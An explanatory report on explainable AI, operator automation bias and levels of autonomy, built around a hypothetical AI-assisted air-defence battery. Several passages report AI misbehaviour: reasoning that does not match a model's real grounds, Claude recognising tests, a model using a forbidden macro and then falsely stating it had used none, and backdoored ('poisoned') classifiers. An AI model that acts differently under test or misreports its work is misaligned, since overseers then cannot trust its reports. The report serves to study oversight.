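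*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Airfield staff could check for this by asking whether track 7 is faster than track 9, then whether track 9 is faster than track 7.

The newest models may be harder to check by reading their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

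### Reading a model's internals

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a simple tool for this, the linear probe. A researcher averages the activations from many texts about one concept, such as cats, to find a direction that stands for the concept. In a more ambitious effort, researchers tried to map millions of such concepts, but in 2024 and 2025 different teams got different maps of the same model.

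*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method for turning a language model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model converts an activation into a short description, and another converts the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The trained systems score 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

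Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions contained signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its scores are poor evidence of how it will behave in the field. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, and added a line stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses another technique to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and also reports reasoning absent from the model's output.

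The descriptions are too unreliable to accept without checking. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* puts their accuracy at about 64% for general themes and 24% for specific quotes or numbers. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training can reward false descriptions, because a description only needs enough information to recover the activation, much as a nickname can identify a person without describing him. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence for this from a closely related system, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Using a copy of the model to describe its own activations does not settle whether the descriptions are true, since *Can LLMs Introspect?*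 (2026) attributes a model's advantage in explaining itself to the shared format of the numbers, not to introspection.

Šekrst and Geld prefer to test explanations by intervention. In their example, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is the deletion test applied inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a rhyme. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and fed the difference back into the model, and the rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. That supports the description in this case, but an investigator would need a similar test for each claim she wanted to rely on.

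All these techniques require access to the model's internals, so an air force that only rents a model over the internet cannot use them without the developer's help. Interpretability research has also become less ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to narrower practical problems, and Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic.

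### Whether readability costs accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that readable models need not be less accurate than unreadable ones, especially when the data already consist of a few meaningful variables. Speed, height and transponder replies are data of this kind, so a scorecard might do as well on them as a neural network, although engineers often defend unreadable models as more accurate.

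Decisions about images are harder to explain, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and nobody can write a short rule that recognises a transport aircraft from thousands of them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) offers a compromise in HiT, an image classifier designed to show how patches of the picture contribute to the label. Its maps of these contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomised the model's weights, which is evidence that the maps reflect what the model computes. However, highlighting a patch on the wing still doesn't show what about the wing mattered.

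The evidence from language models is mixed. The latest models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which suggests that their reasoning is becoming harder to read as they grow more capable. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was far more likely than its non-reasoning counterpart to acknowledge the professor's influence. In Young's data, the six most accurate models acknowledged the hint in 78% of cases on average, compared with 60% for the six least accurate. A comparison of twelve models that differ in many other ways cannot show that accuracy makes reasoning more faithful, but it gives no sign that accuracy makes reasoning less faithful.

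The battery's engineers can measure how much accuracy they lose by using a scorecard instead of a network. They can train both on the same tracks and compare their errors on tracks that neither has seen, with separate counts for fog, helicopters and damaged aircraft. If the scorecard makes four errors in a thousand and the network makes one, an official has to decide whether readability is worth three more errors per thousand. The engineers could also combine the two by using the network to score only the camera image and entering that score as one line on the scorecard. An investigator could then read every other line, and would know to examine the network if its score had decided the result.

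## What explanations do to operators' decisions

An explanation can be exactly right about what caused the network's label and still not help the operator, who has seconds to decide whether the gun may fire. The squadron cares whether the operator and the battery together decide better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This depends on how often the operator rejects wrong advice and accepts correct advice.

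Overall accuracy can hide a dangerous change in these rates. Suppose that in consent mode the battery proposes 100 engagements, 90 against drones and ten against friendly aircraft. An operator who rejects six of the friendly aircraft and three of the drones is right 93 times. The designers then add a heat map, and he becomes more trusting. He rejects only four of the friendly aircraft and one of the drones, so he is again right 93 times, but the gun has fired at six friendly aircraft instead of four.

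### Adding an explanation to a label and a score

Early experiments often compared human-AI teams only with people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) examined eight experiments in which explanations had seemed to help, and found that in all eight the AI would have done better without the people. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is this much more accurate than the person, an explanation can raise the team's score simply by persuading people to accept the AI's answers.

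Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants, recruited from an online marketplace for small jobs, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

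On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding highlights did not change accuracy significantly (88%). The other two tasks showed the same pattern, and highlights picked by hand did no better than automatic ones.

The averages were flat because gains and losses cancelled out. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the explanation improved decisions by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books and had learned to rely on it less. A heat map might likewise help the battery's operator when the camera shows an obvious transport, and mislead them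 when the object is a grey speck.

Explanations did not help professionals either. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which fraud analysts judged past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. None of three popular explanation methods improved the analysts' decisions over the AI's prediction alone. In a second experiment, which simulated matching scientific papers to reviewers, highlighted information made participants more confident but their decisions significantly worse. Most of them believed the highlights had helped, so operators' satisfaction in a vendor's survey would be poor evidence that an explanation works.

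DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, reported more favourable results. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, by programme manager Turek, states that the programme's user studies had about 12,700 participants, 1,900 guided by a researcher and 10,800 unsupervised. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

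Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, particularly in unusual cases. This seems to conflict with the results from the beer reviews and the logic questions, and he gives no effect sizes to compare. Both findings could be true if explanations help people who know enough to recognise a bad reason and mislead those who don't. Another of the programme's studies shows how an explanation can succeed without improving a decision. Radiologists saw example X-rays chosen to show how an AI recognises a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the AI's answer than at diagnosing the condition. An operator who can predict that the battery will classify an object as a drone may still not know what it is.

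The best overall estimate comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of many experiments. People given an AI's advice with an explanation performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but most of that benefit came from the advice. Across 7,706 participants, adding an explanation to the advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, which is about one percentage point if operators' scores typically differ from the average by ten points.

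Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag found an effect of 0.05 in the experiments with a low risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. He found no significant difference among counterfactuals, nearest examples, and heat maps and similar displays. An explanation could still help with a particular task, but the average gives a buyer no reason to assume that the battery's heat map is useful.

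Most of these experiments took place in conditions very different from those at an airfield. In the review tasks, Bansal and colleagues paid participants five cents for each right answer, plus bonuses, and told them after every answer whether they had been right. The battery's operator risks lives, works at night, and may never learn that a drone he rejected was real. The higher stakes could make him more careful than an online worker, or fatigue and fear could make him less careful. Designers should test for the danger these experiments identify, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would make the same mistakes.

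### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

Automation bias has two forms. An operator makes an error of commission if he agrees to fire on a transport because the battery labeled it a drone, and an error of omission if he misses a real drone because the battery raised no alarm. The opposite failure, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject advice he should accept. At the airfield, an operator could keep overruling a correct "drone" label until the drone reaches the parked aircraft.

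Two experiments measured reliance on advice in a task similar to the battery's. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, a supposed AI or human analyst usually gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters chose at random whether this advice was right, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

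Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. They estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers 20% of the time after receiving an AI's advice. The estimate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects the overconfidence.

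These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance, not error. The participants were also close to guessing. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 of five aircraft, compared with the 2.5 expected by chance. People who are nearly guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. Trained operators have more reason to, so the curve may look different for them.

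Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier images, in which participants could check the AI's advice by eye. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%.

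The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took part three years later, when AI was much more familiar. The statistical adjustment accounts for only some of these differences. The cadets were also students earning a little course credit, not air-defence crews at the end of a shift. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice anything the adviser had missed.

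The two aircraft experiments measured how readily people follow bad advice when it comes without an explanation. Explanations on the operator's console are supposed to reduce this problem.

### What reduces each kind of error

Training is the easiest remedy for armed forces to apply, and the cadets followed wrong advice less often, which is consistent with training having worked. It may help less with unwarranted rejection. The cadets did no better than the civilians on Kahn and colleagues' measure of this, although the measure could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. A course that only warns operators about automation bias could make them reject more correct labels. It would make sense to train the battery's operators on recorded tracks that include both the network's typical errors and correct labels that look wrong, and to tell them each time which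 they had seen.

Showing uncertainty gives the operator a reason to check some labels more carefully than others. It works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 are right. Neural networks often give badly calibrated scores. Bansal and colleagues corrected theirs with a separate set of examples before showing them to participants. The battery's engineers could do the same with recorded tracks, but the correction would hold only for conditions like those in the recordings. All of Bansal's assisted participants saw both the answer and its confidence score, so the experiment cannot separate how much each contributed to the improvement.

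Bansal and colleagues tested a variation on this idea. They highlighted the evidence for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and for the two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in the uncertain cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Operators also respond to what they hear about a system's testing. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good judgment by the cadets, and in service it would be. In the experiment, however, both advisers were wrong equally often, so the description misled the cadets. A squadron that tells its crews that the battery is well tested should therefore also tell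 them in which conditions it was tested.

Asking operators for their judgment first prevents them from simply reading the answer off the screen. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs make people think critically about an AI's output and check it independently. The two aircraft experiments had every participant answer before seeing the advice, so they cannot show how much this helps. Asking first also takes time, and an operator with eight tracks and 10 seconds cannot judge each one twice. The battery could instead hide its label briefly only when its score is low or its monitor flags an unfamiliar track. But operators would then learn that a hidden label marks a doubtful classification, and might stop looking critically at the rest.

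An earlier review, also cited by Kahn and colleagues, found more automation bias when people worked with consistently accurate automation than when its accuracy varied. Operators of a more accurate network may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors, even though it makes fewer.

### Wood's case for handlers over explanations

If explanations do so little for operators, armed forces could stop asking for them at the console. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) gives the fullest argument for something close to this. Wood, a philosopher, accepts that explanations help the engineers who design a system and find its faults. He denies that they help the people who use it in combat very much, and says these users need to be able to predict what the system will do.

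Wood begins with weapons that contain no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar signals. Soldiers can use these responsibly if they know when they will work and when they won't, even if they cannot explain the circuits. He then turns to AI systems that nobody can fully explain. If such a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. An explanation prepared in advance would be far too long to use because it would have to cover every angle, temperature and light level the weapon might meet.

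Wood argues that when a person does supervise the weapon, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters and a full one may take too long to read. He borrows Cynthia Rudin's example of a picture for which the heat map explaining the label "husky" looks almost the same as the one explaining the label "flute". He also worries that explanations will make commanders think any generally trained operator can run any system. Officials could then treat explainability as a formality and neglect training crews on the particular weapon.

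Wood's alternative is modelled on the dog handler, who cannot see into a combat dog's mind but knows from long training together when it is reliable and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might understand the dog's drives better than the handler does and still be worse at predicting its behaviour. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, which Wood can tell apart but a stranger could not, even with a written description. He wants AI weapons to have handlers who each train with one system from its development onwards.

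The argument is strong against a heat map that the operator has three seconds to read, and the experiments above mostly support it. But the comparison with dogs fails on an important point, because a handler learns from seeing his dog make mistakes and an operator rarely sees the network make one. At the earlier example's rate of one mistake every 25 days, an operator who works one shift in three will see one about every 75 days. Engineers may have retrained the network twice in that time, and it may no longer make the mistakes he has learned to expect. Every battery with the same network will also share its faults, whereas one badly trained dog does not affect the others. Simulated tracks can give operators more practice, but only with mistakes that the testers already know about.

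The claim that explanations help people find faults is the easiest part of the case for explanation to defend, since Wood concedes it. DARPA's researchers built a tool for detecting "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appears, such as a patch of a certain colour. According to Turek, a person using the tool did better than the automatic detectors available in September 2020. Ordinary testing could easily miss the trigger, because the classifier behaves normally until the trigger appears, so a buyer who relied on good test scores alone would be exposed to this attack. Testing a system's reliability and examining the reasons for its outputs are therefore complementary.

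Explanations may help the operator himself in novel cases. Suppose the console shows that the battery labelled a track as a drone mainly because it sends no transponder reply, and the operator has just heard over the radio that a damaged transport has lost its transponder. He can reject the label without knowing anything about neural networks. He could not have learned the reason for the label from a calibrated score of 0.97 or from long experience with the battery. The explanation helps because it identifies a single fact that he can check against information the battery lacks. A bright patch on a wing gives him no such fact. Turek's finding about unusual cases supports this use of explanations, but there are no published effect sizes for a task like the battery's, so the benefit still needs to be tested.

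The argument from responsibility is that a person cannot fairly be held responsible for a decision he had no means of understanding. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence research laboratory list six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed, including enough time to decide, the ability to predict the system, and enough understanding of it to know the rationale for its recommendations. Wood's handler would do well on prediction but might do badly on understanding the rationale. Boardman and McNeish also describe the danger of a "moral crumple zone", a person whose main function is to take the blame for a system he could not really control. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarising a 2025 seminar on responsible AI, add that explanations let users verify that a decision rested on valid, unbiased data.

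This supports giving explanations to investigators, who have time to test them, more clearly than giving them to operators. A useless explanation could make matters worse for the operator, because an inquiry might conclude that he had the reasons on his screen and should have known better.

The dispute over the USS Vincennes shows why investigators need a record of both the machine's output and the crew's response. In 1988 the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. Wood attributes this partly to overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system and a poor interface. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Making crews more sceptical of the machine would address overconfidence, but it would be the wrong remedy if the crew had rejected a correct output.

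### Testing an explanation with planted errors

A squadron can test whether the explanation on its console helps its own operators, even if the broader argument about explanations remains unsettled. Testers plant labels they know are wrong, then count how many the operators catch with and without the explanation.

The planted errors should be mistakes the network actually makes. If the testers just changed "friendly" to "drone" on the screen, they would have no genuine explanation to show beside the false label. They can find mistakes in recorded tracks, or add fog or damage to images until the network makes one, and then let the software produce its usual explanation. Wrong labels should be rare, as in any trial of the operators.

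The testers then divide the operators at random into groups that see different consoles:

- the label and a calibrated score
- the label, the score and the explanation
- the label, the score and a fake explanation, such as a heat map from a network with random weights

If operators also accept more labels with the fake heat map, they are responding to the presence of a picture rather than its content. The testers should also score the network alone and a group of operators who see the camera and radar but no label, to find out whether operators and the network do better together than either does alone. Having each operator use every console would require fewer people, but what operators learned on one console could affect their results on the next.

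Everyone in the test works at the real pace, with up to eight tracks and 10 seconds for each decision. If an operator is still reading when the time runs out, the system holds fire in consent mode but fires in veto mode. An explanation that takes four seconds to read could therefore reduce wrong shots in consent mode and increase them in veto mode, so the testers need separate results for each.

They should also separate errors whose explanation looks odd, such as a heat map centred on a cloud, from errors whose explanation looks sensible. An invented result shows why:

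| Console | Wrong labels rejected, odd explanation | Wrong labels rejected, sensible explanation | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and score | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Label, score and explanation | 90% | 55% | 4% |

If the two kinds of error are equally common, showing explanations raises the overall catch rate from 70% to 72.5%. If four in five errors come with a sensible-looking explanation, showing them lowers the rate to 62%. The testers therefore have to estimate the mix of errors the network makes at the airfield. A demonstration built from the vendor's favourite examples would give the wrong answer. Neither console meets the earlier requirement to reject 90% of wrong labels, and the number of planted errors needed to prove such a rate has to be calculated separately.

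With a result like this, the squadron should remove the heat map from the operator's screen but keep it in the developers' tools, where a highlighted cloud is a useful clue. It could then try a different explanation, perhaps the text "no transponder reply", and repeat the test. It would also have to retest after a major retraining, because the explanations for the new network's mistakes may be more convincing.

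## Levels of autonomy and how a system moves between them

Even an operator who catches most wrong labels can run out of time. The battery's mode and the number of other tracks he has to check determine whether his judgment affects a particular shot. Engineers have tried since the 1970s to describe such divisions of work between operator and machine on a scale.

### From one scale to several

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known scale while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles. At the time, people commonly thought of a system as either automated or not. Later writers usually shorten the ten levels to something like this:

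| Level | What the computer does | Battery mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Command |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Independent |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | |
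| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6, where an operator's inaction goes from preventing the shot to allowing it. A designer who chooses between them therefore decides whether the system fires when the operator is asleep, busy with another track or cut off from the battery. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the system reports to the operator afterwards.

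A single autonomy level does not show which part of a job the machine has taken over. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens assigned separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The battery's modes differ mainly in the level for choosing an action. Calling consent mode "level 5" hides that the operator approves shots using tracks and labels that nobody else has checked.

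British defence researchers developed PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks) for fighter cockpits at about the same time. It has six levels: commanded, at call, advisory, in support, direct support and automatic. "In support" corresponds roughly to consent, and "direct support" to veto. PACT's main addition was to let the pilot agree a level for each task before take-off and change it in flight. A pilot might put decoy flare release on automatic but keep weapons release on commanded.

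### The case against levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The board, which advises the Pentagon, had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of them and found the studies "not particularly helpful" to designers. It argued that levels focus attention on the computer instead of on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also imply that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission, although it may be at several levels at once for different functions. The board believed that designers who treated the levels as a roadmap had built machines with specific functions but little overall resilience.

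The Defense Science Board proposed that designers instead state which decisions belong to the person and which to the computer, for each rank of user and each phase of a mission. They would also state what the larger system loses for each gain. For the battery, they would have to say who decides on a quiet night, during an attack, and just afterwards, when the gun is nearly empty and a transport pilot is asking to land.

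Sheridan replied to such critics in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the 1978 paper was never intended to guide design. The criticism still applies to designers who used the scale that way. The newer schemes had already answered part of the board's criticism, since the 2000 model separates functions and PACT separates tasks. But even detailed scales may predict human performance poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that models of human-automation interaction were of little use in predicting it.

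A single scale also implies that the machine can gain control only if a person gives it up. The corridor monitor is a counterexample because it is fully automatic, yet the operator loses no decision he would want to make.

The Pentagon still sorts weapons into classes in Directive 3000.09. These classes are easier to defend than a design scale, because officials need a cutoff to decide which weapons require a special review.

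### Four drones and one operator

Suppose four drones approach the airfield together at 40 metres per second. The radar detects them 1,500 metres before the last point at which the gun can stop them, which leaves 37.5 seconds. The network takes 5 seconds to label all four, and the operator then needs 10 seconds to check each track and consent. He finishes the first three at 15, 25 and 35 seconds, but would finish the fourth at 45 seconds, which is 7.5 seconds too late.

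Tracks handled = (37.5 − 5) ÷ 10 = 3.25, or three complete tracks

In veto mode with a 10-second delay, the battery could announce all four tracks at once and fire at 15 seconds on any that the operator had not stopped. It would miss no drones, but the operator would have time to check only one track. As a compromise, the battery could ask for consent until 35 seconds have passed, then fire on any remaining tracks.

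The table compares these arrangements for two attacks. In the first, all four tracks are drones. In the second, one of the four is a friendly aircraft that the network has labelled as a drone. The operator checks tracks in random order, catches nine out of ten wrong labels and never rejects a correct one. For simplicity, the gun fires instantly and always hits.

| Arrangement | Tracks checked | Drones missed in the first attack | Chance of firing on the friendly aircraft in the second |
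|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 3 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Veto with a 10-second delay | 1 | 0 | 77.5% |
| Consent until 35 seconds, then automatic | 3 | 0 | 32.5% |
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Veto mode is much closer to independent mode than to consent mode, even though an operator is watching. The compromise is better, and the designers could improve it by having the operator check the least certain labels first. That would help only if the network's confidence scores were reliable. If the network mislabelled a transport with a score of 0.97, for example, the operator would check that label last.

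The squadron may not need to raise the level. If a better console cut the time for each consent from 10 seconds to 8, the operator would finish the fourth track with half a second to spare. An extra 300 metres of radar range would also be just enough. A second operator would raise the capacity to six tracks, but the enemy could then send seven drones.

### How long to wait for a person

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) gives a method for calculating when a machine should stop waiting for a human to decide. In its notation, H(5)A is a strategy that gives a human five minutes to decide and then lets the software agent decide. The compromise above is the same strategy with a limit of 30 seconds.

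In their model, a decision is worth its expected quality minus the cost of the delay. Let Q_H be the quality of the person's decision and Q_A that of the machine's, and treat both as constant. Let W(t) be the cost of waiting until time *t*, P(t) the probability density of the person answering at that moment, and S(T) the chance that he has not answered by the deadline *T*. The strategy's expected value is then

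∫₀ᵀ P(t)·(Q_H − W(t)) dt + S(T)·(Q_A − W(T))

The first term covers the cases in which the person answers in time, and the second covers those in which the machine takes over. Differentiating with respect to *T* shows that a slightly later deadline is worthwhile as long as

[P(T) ÷ S(T)] × (Q_H − Q_A) > W′(T)

The fraction is the rate at which a person who has not yet answered will answer. That rate times the gain in quality is the benefit of waiting a little longer, and W′(T) is the loss. Suppose an operator who has not yet answered has about a 10% chance of answering in the next second, and his decision is worth 20 points more than the battery's. Waiting another second is then worth about 2 points. If waiting that second loses almost nothing while the drone is distant but 5 points when it is close, the battery should wait at first and later decide for itself, which may mean holding fire.

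Scerri and colleagues developed the method after simpler rules had failed in their own office. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants, each called Friday, to reschedule meetings and volunteer people for presentations. At first, a Friday that had learned to ask its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, but when one user did not answer in time, his Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

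A fixed limit gives the decision to the machine whether or not it can decide well, and so does veto mode. The researchers' solution was to plan a whole sequence of transfers in advance, including actions that allow more time to decide. A Friday could postpone a meeting once, long enough for its user to reply. At the airfield, a controller could ask a returning transport to circle outside the gun's range, which uses fuel but gives the operator one less track to judge. The researchers used the new version for more than six months and report that it consistently made sensible decisions. Some users still wanted firm limits, so the researchers added constraints that could forbid or require particular actions.

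Such constraints would be essential for a weapon. If the enemy jams the communication link, the operator is less likely to answer, and the calculated benefit of waiting for him falls. The formula would therefore make the battery act alone sooner when the enemy is interfering with it. The method also needs a common unit for wrong shots and missed drones. The office trial shows that the method can work when mistakes waste people's time, but not how to weigh damaged aircraft against a pilot's life.

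### Changing the mode

A sensible rule would let the software lower the battery's level of autonomy at any time, but allow only a named commander to raise it. Each increase would last for a stated period, perhaps two hours, and the battery would then return to the consent level unless the commander renewed the order. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar principle to software agents. An agent may be able to predict which behaviour will earn it more freedom, but it should not put gaining that freedom ahead of the limits its user has set.

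A reading outside the operating envelope or an alarm about an unfamiliar track can make the battery step down from operator veto to operator consent. A lost link is harder to handle because the operator can no longer give consent. The designers have to decide in advance whether the battery then holds fire or continues within limits a commander has already set.

Boardman and McNeish write that live supervision may also fail when the required response is too fast, when there are too many systems to watch, or when the information is too complex for a person to process. They suggest that control may then be feasible only in advance. Commanders can limit where, when and how a system operates, programme its responses to specific situations and set conditions for aborting. When they set these controls, commanders have to anticipate the legal and ethical problems that a person would otherwise have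 dealt with at the time.

Stepping down to consent also takes time, because the operator has to work out what is happening before he can decide. In a 2017 driving-simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car. If the battery's operator needed 10 seconds to understand the situation when the four drones appeared, he would have 22.5 seconds left after labelling, enough for two consents. If he needed 25 seconds, he would not have time for any. The battery should therefore step down early, for example when visibility falls to 2,500 metres and the sky is empty, instead of waiting for the 2,000-metre limit.

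Supervising a reliable machine makes it harder to take over from it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing number of jobs in which operators have great responsibility but "very little to do". Bainbridge (1983) pointed out the irony that designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then expect him to take over when conditions become abnormal, by which time he may be out of practice.

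Experiments support part of this concern. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people an automated aid for car-navigation decisions and then made it fail. Those who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well than those who had worked manually, and took longer to decide after the failure.

When only part of a task is automated, moving up the scale does not always reduce the operator's awareness, because the effect depends on which function the computer takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task. While the computer worked, they benefited most from having it carry out the actions, but they recovered less well when it failed. Their awareness was higher, and their workload lower, when the computer chose among the options. Both experiments used simplified laboratory tasks, so the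 battery's crew should practise sudden handovers on the real console.

### Modes in service

Navies have used automatic firing modes for decades. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which date from the 1970s and protect ships from incoming missiles. A person must activate the guns, and they then search for, track and fire at anything that fits a preset profile, such as a range of speeds and angles of approach. Operators set the limits, watch the gun and can disable it. The guns do not use AI. They also destroy friendly targets that fit the profile. In 1996 the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members ejected safely.

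The US Navy's Aegis system, which controls a warship's air defences, has a wider range of modes. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes them in *Army of None* (2018). A person decides whether to fire in the manual, semi-automatic and "Auto SM" modes. In "Auto-Special", the ship fires at any threat that matches rules the crew has written, unless somebody stops it. A separate physical switch prevents firing in any mode. The battery's designers could copy both ideas by letting the commander approve automatic fire for one narrow class of track and by fitting a switch that works even if the software registers the wrong mode.

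Some drones can operate at a higher level of autonomy than their users permit. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discusses Anduril's Altius, which can carry out a whole mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether it attacks, so its design and operating procedures make it a semi-autonomous weapon in use. The harder such a limit is to remove, the better it works. A crew under fire can ignore a written procedure, but a software lock stops them unless they have the key. The manufacturer could still remove the lock with an update, so testers should check the limit again after each one.

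In Ukraine, radio jamming has led developers to automate drones one function at a time. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law numbers its levels of autonomy roughly by function, beginning with homing on a chosen target in the last part of the flight and later adding target detection, navigation, and take-off and landing. Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course after losing contact. Losing the link therefore made the drones more independent. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

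A weapon can also become more autonomous without anyone changing its mode. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, they may no longer be attacking the group the commander selected. A time limit on the commander's approval would reduce this risk, though some flights would be wasted.

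### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. It can fire automatically or on its crew's decision.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft electronically but received no reply identifying it as friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

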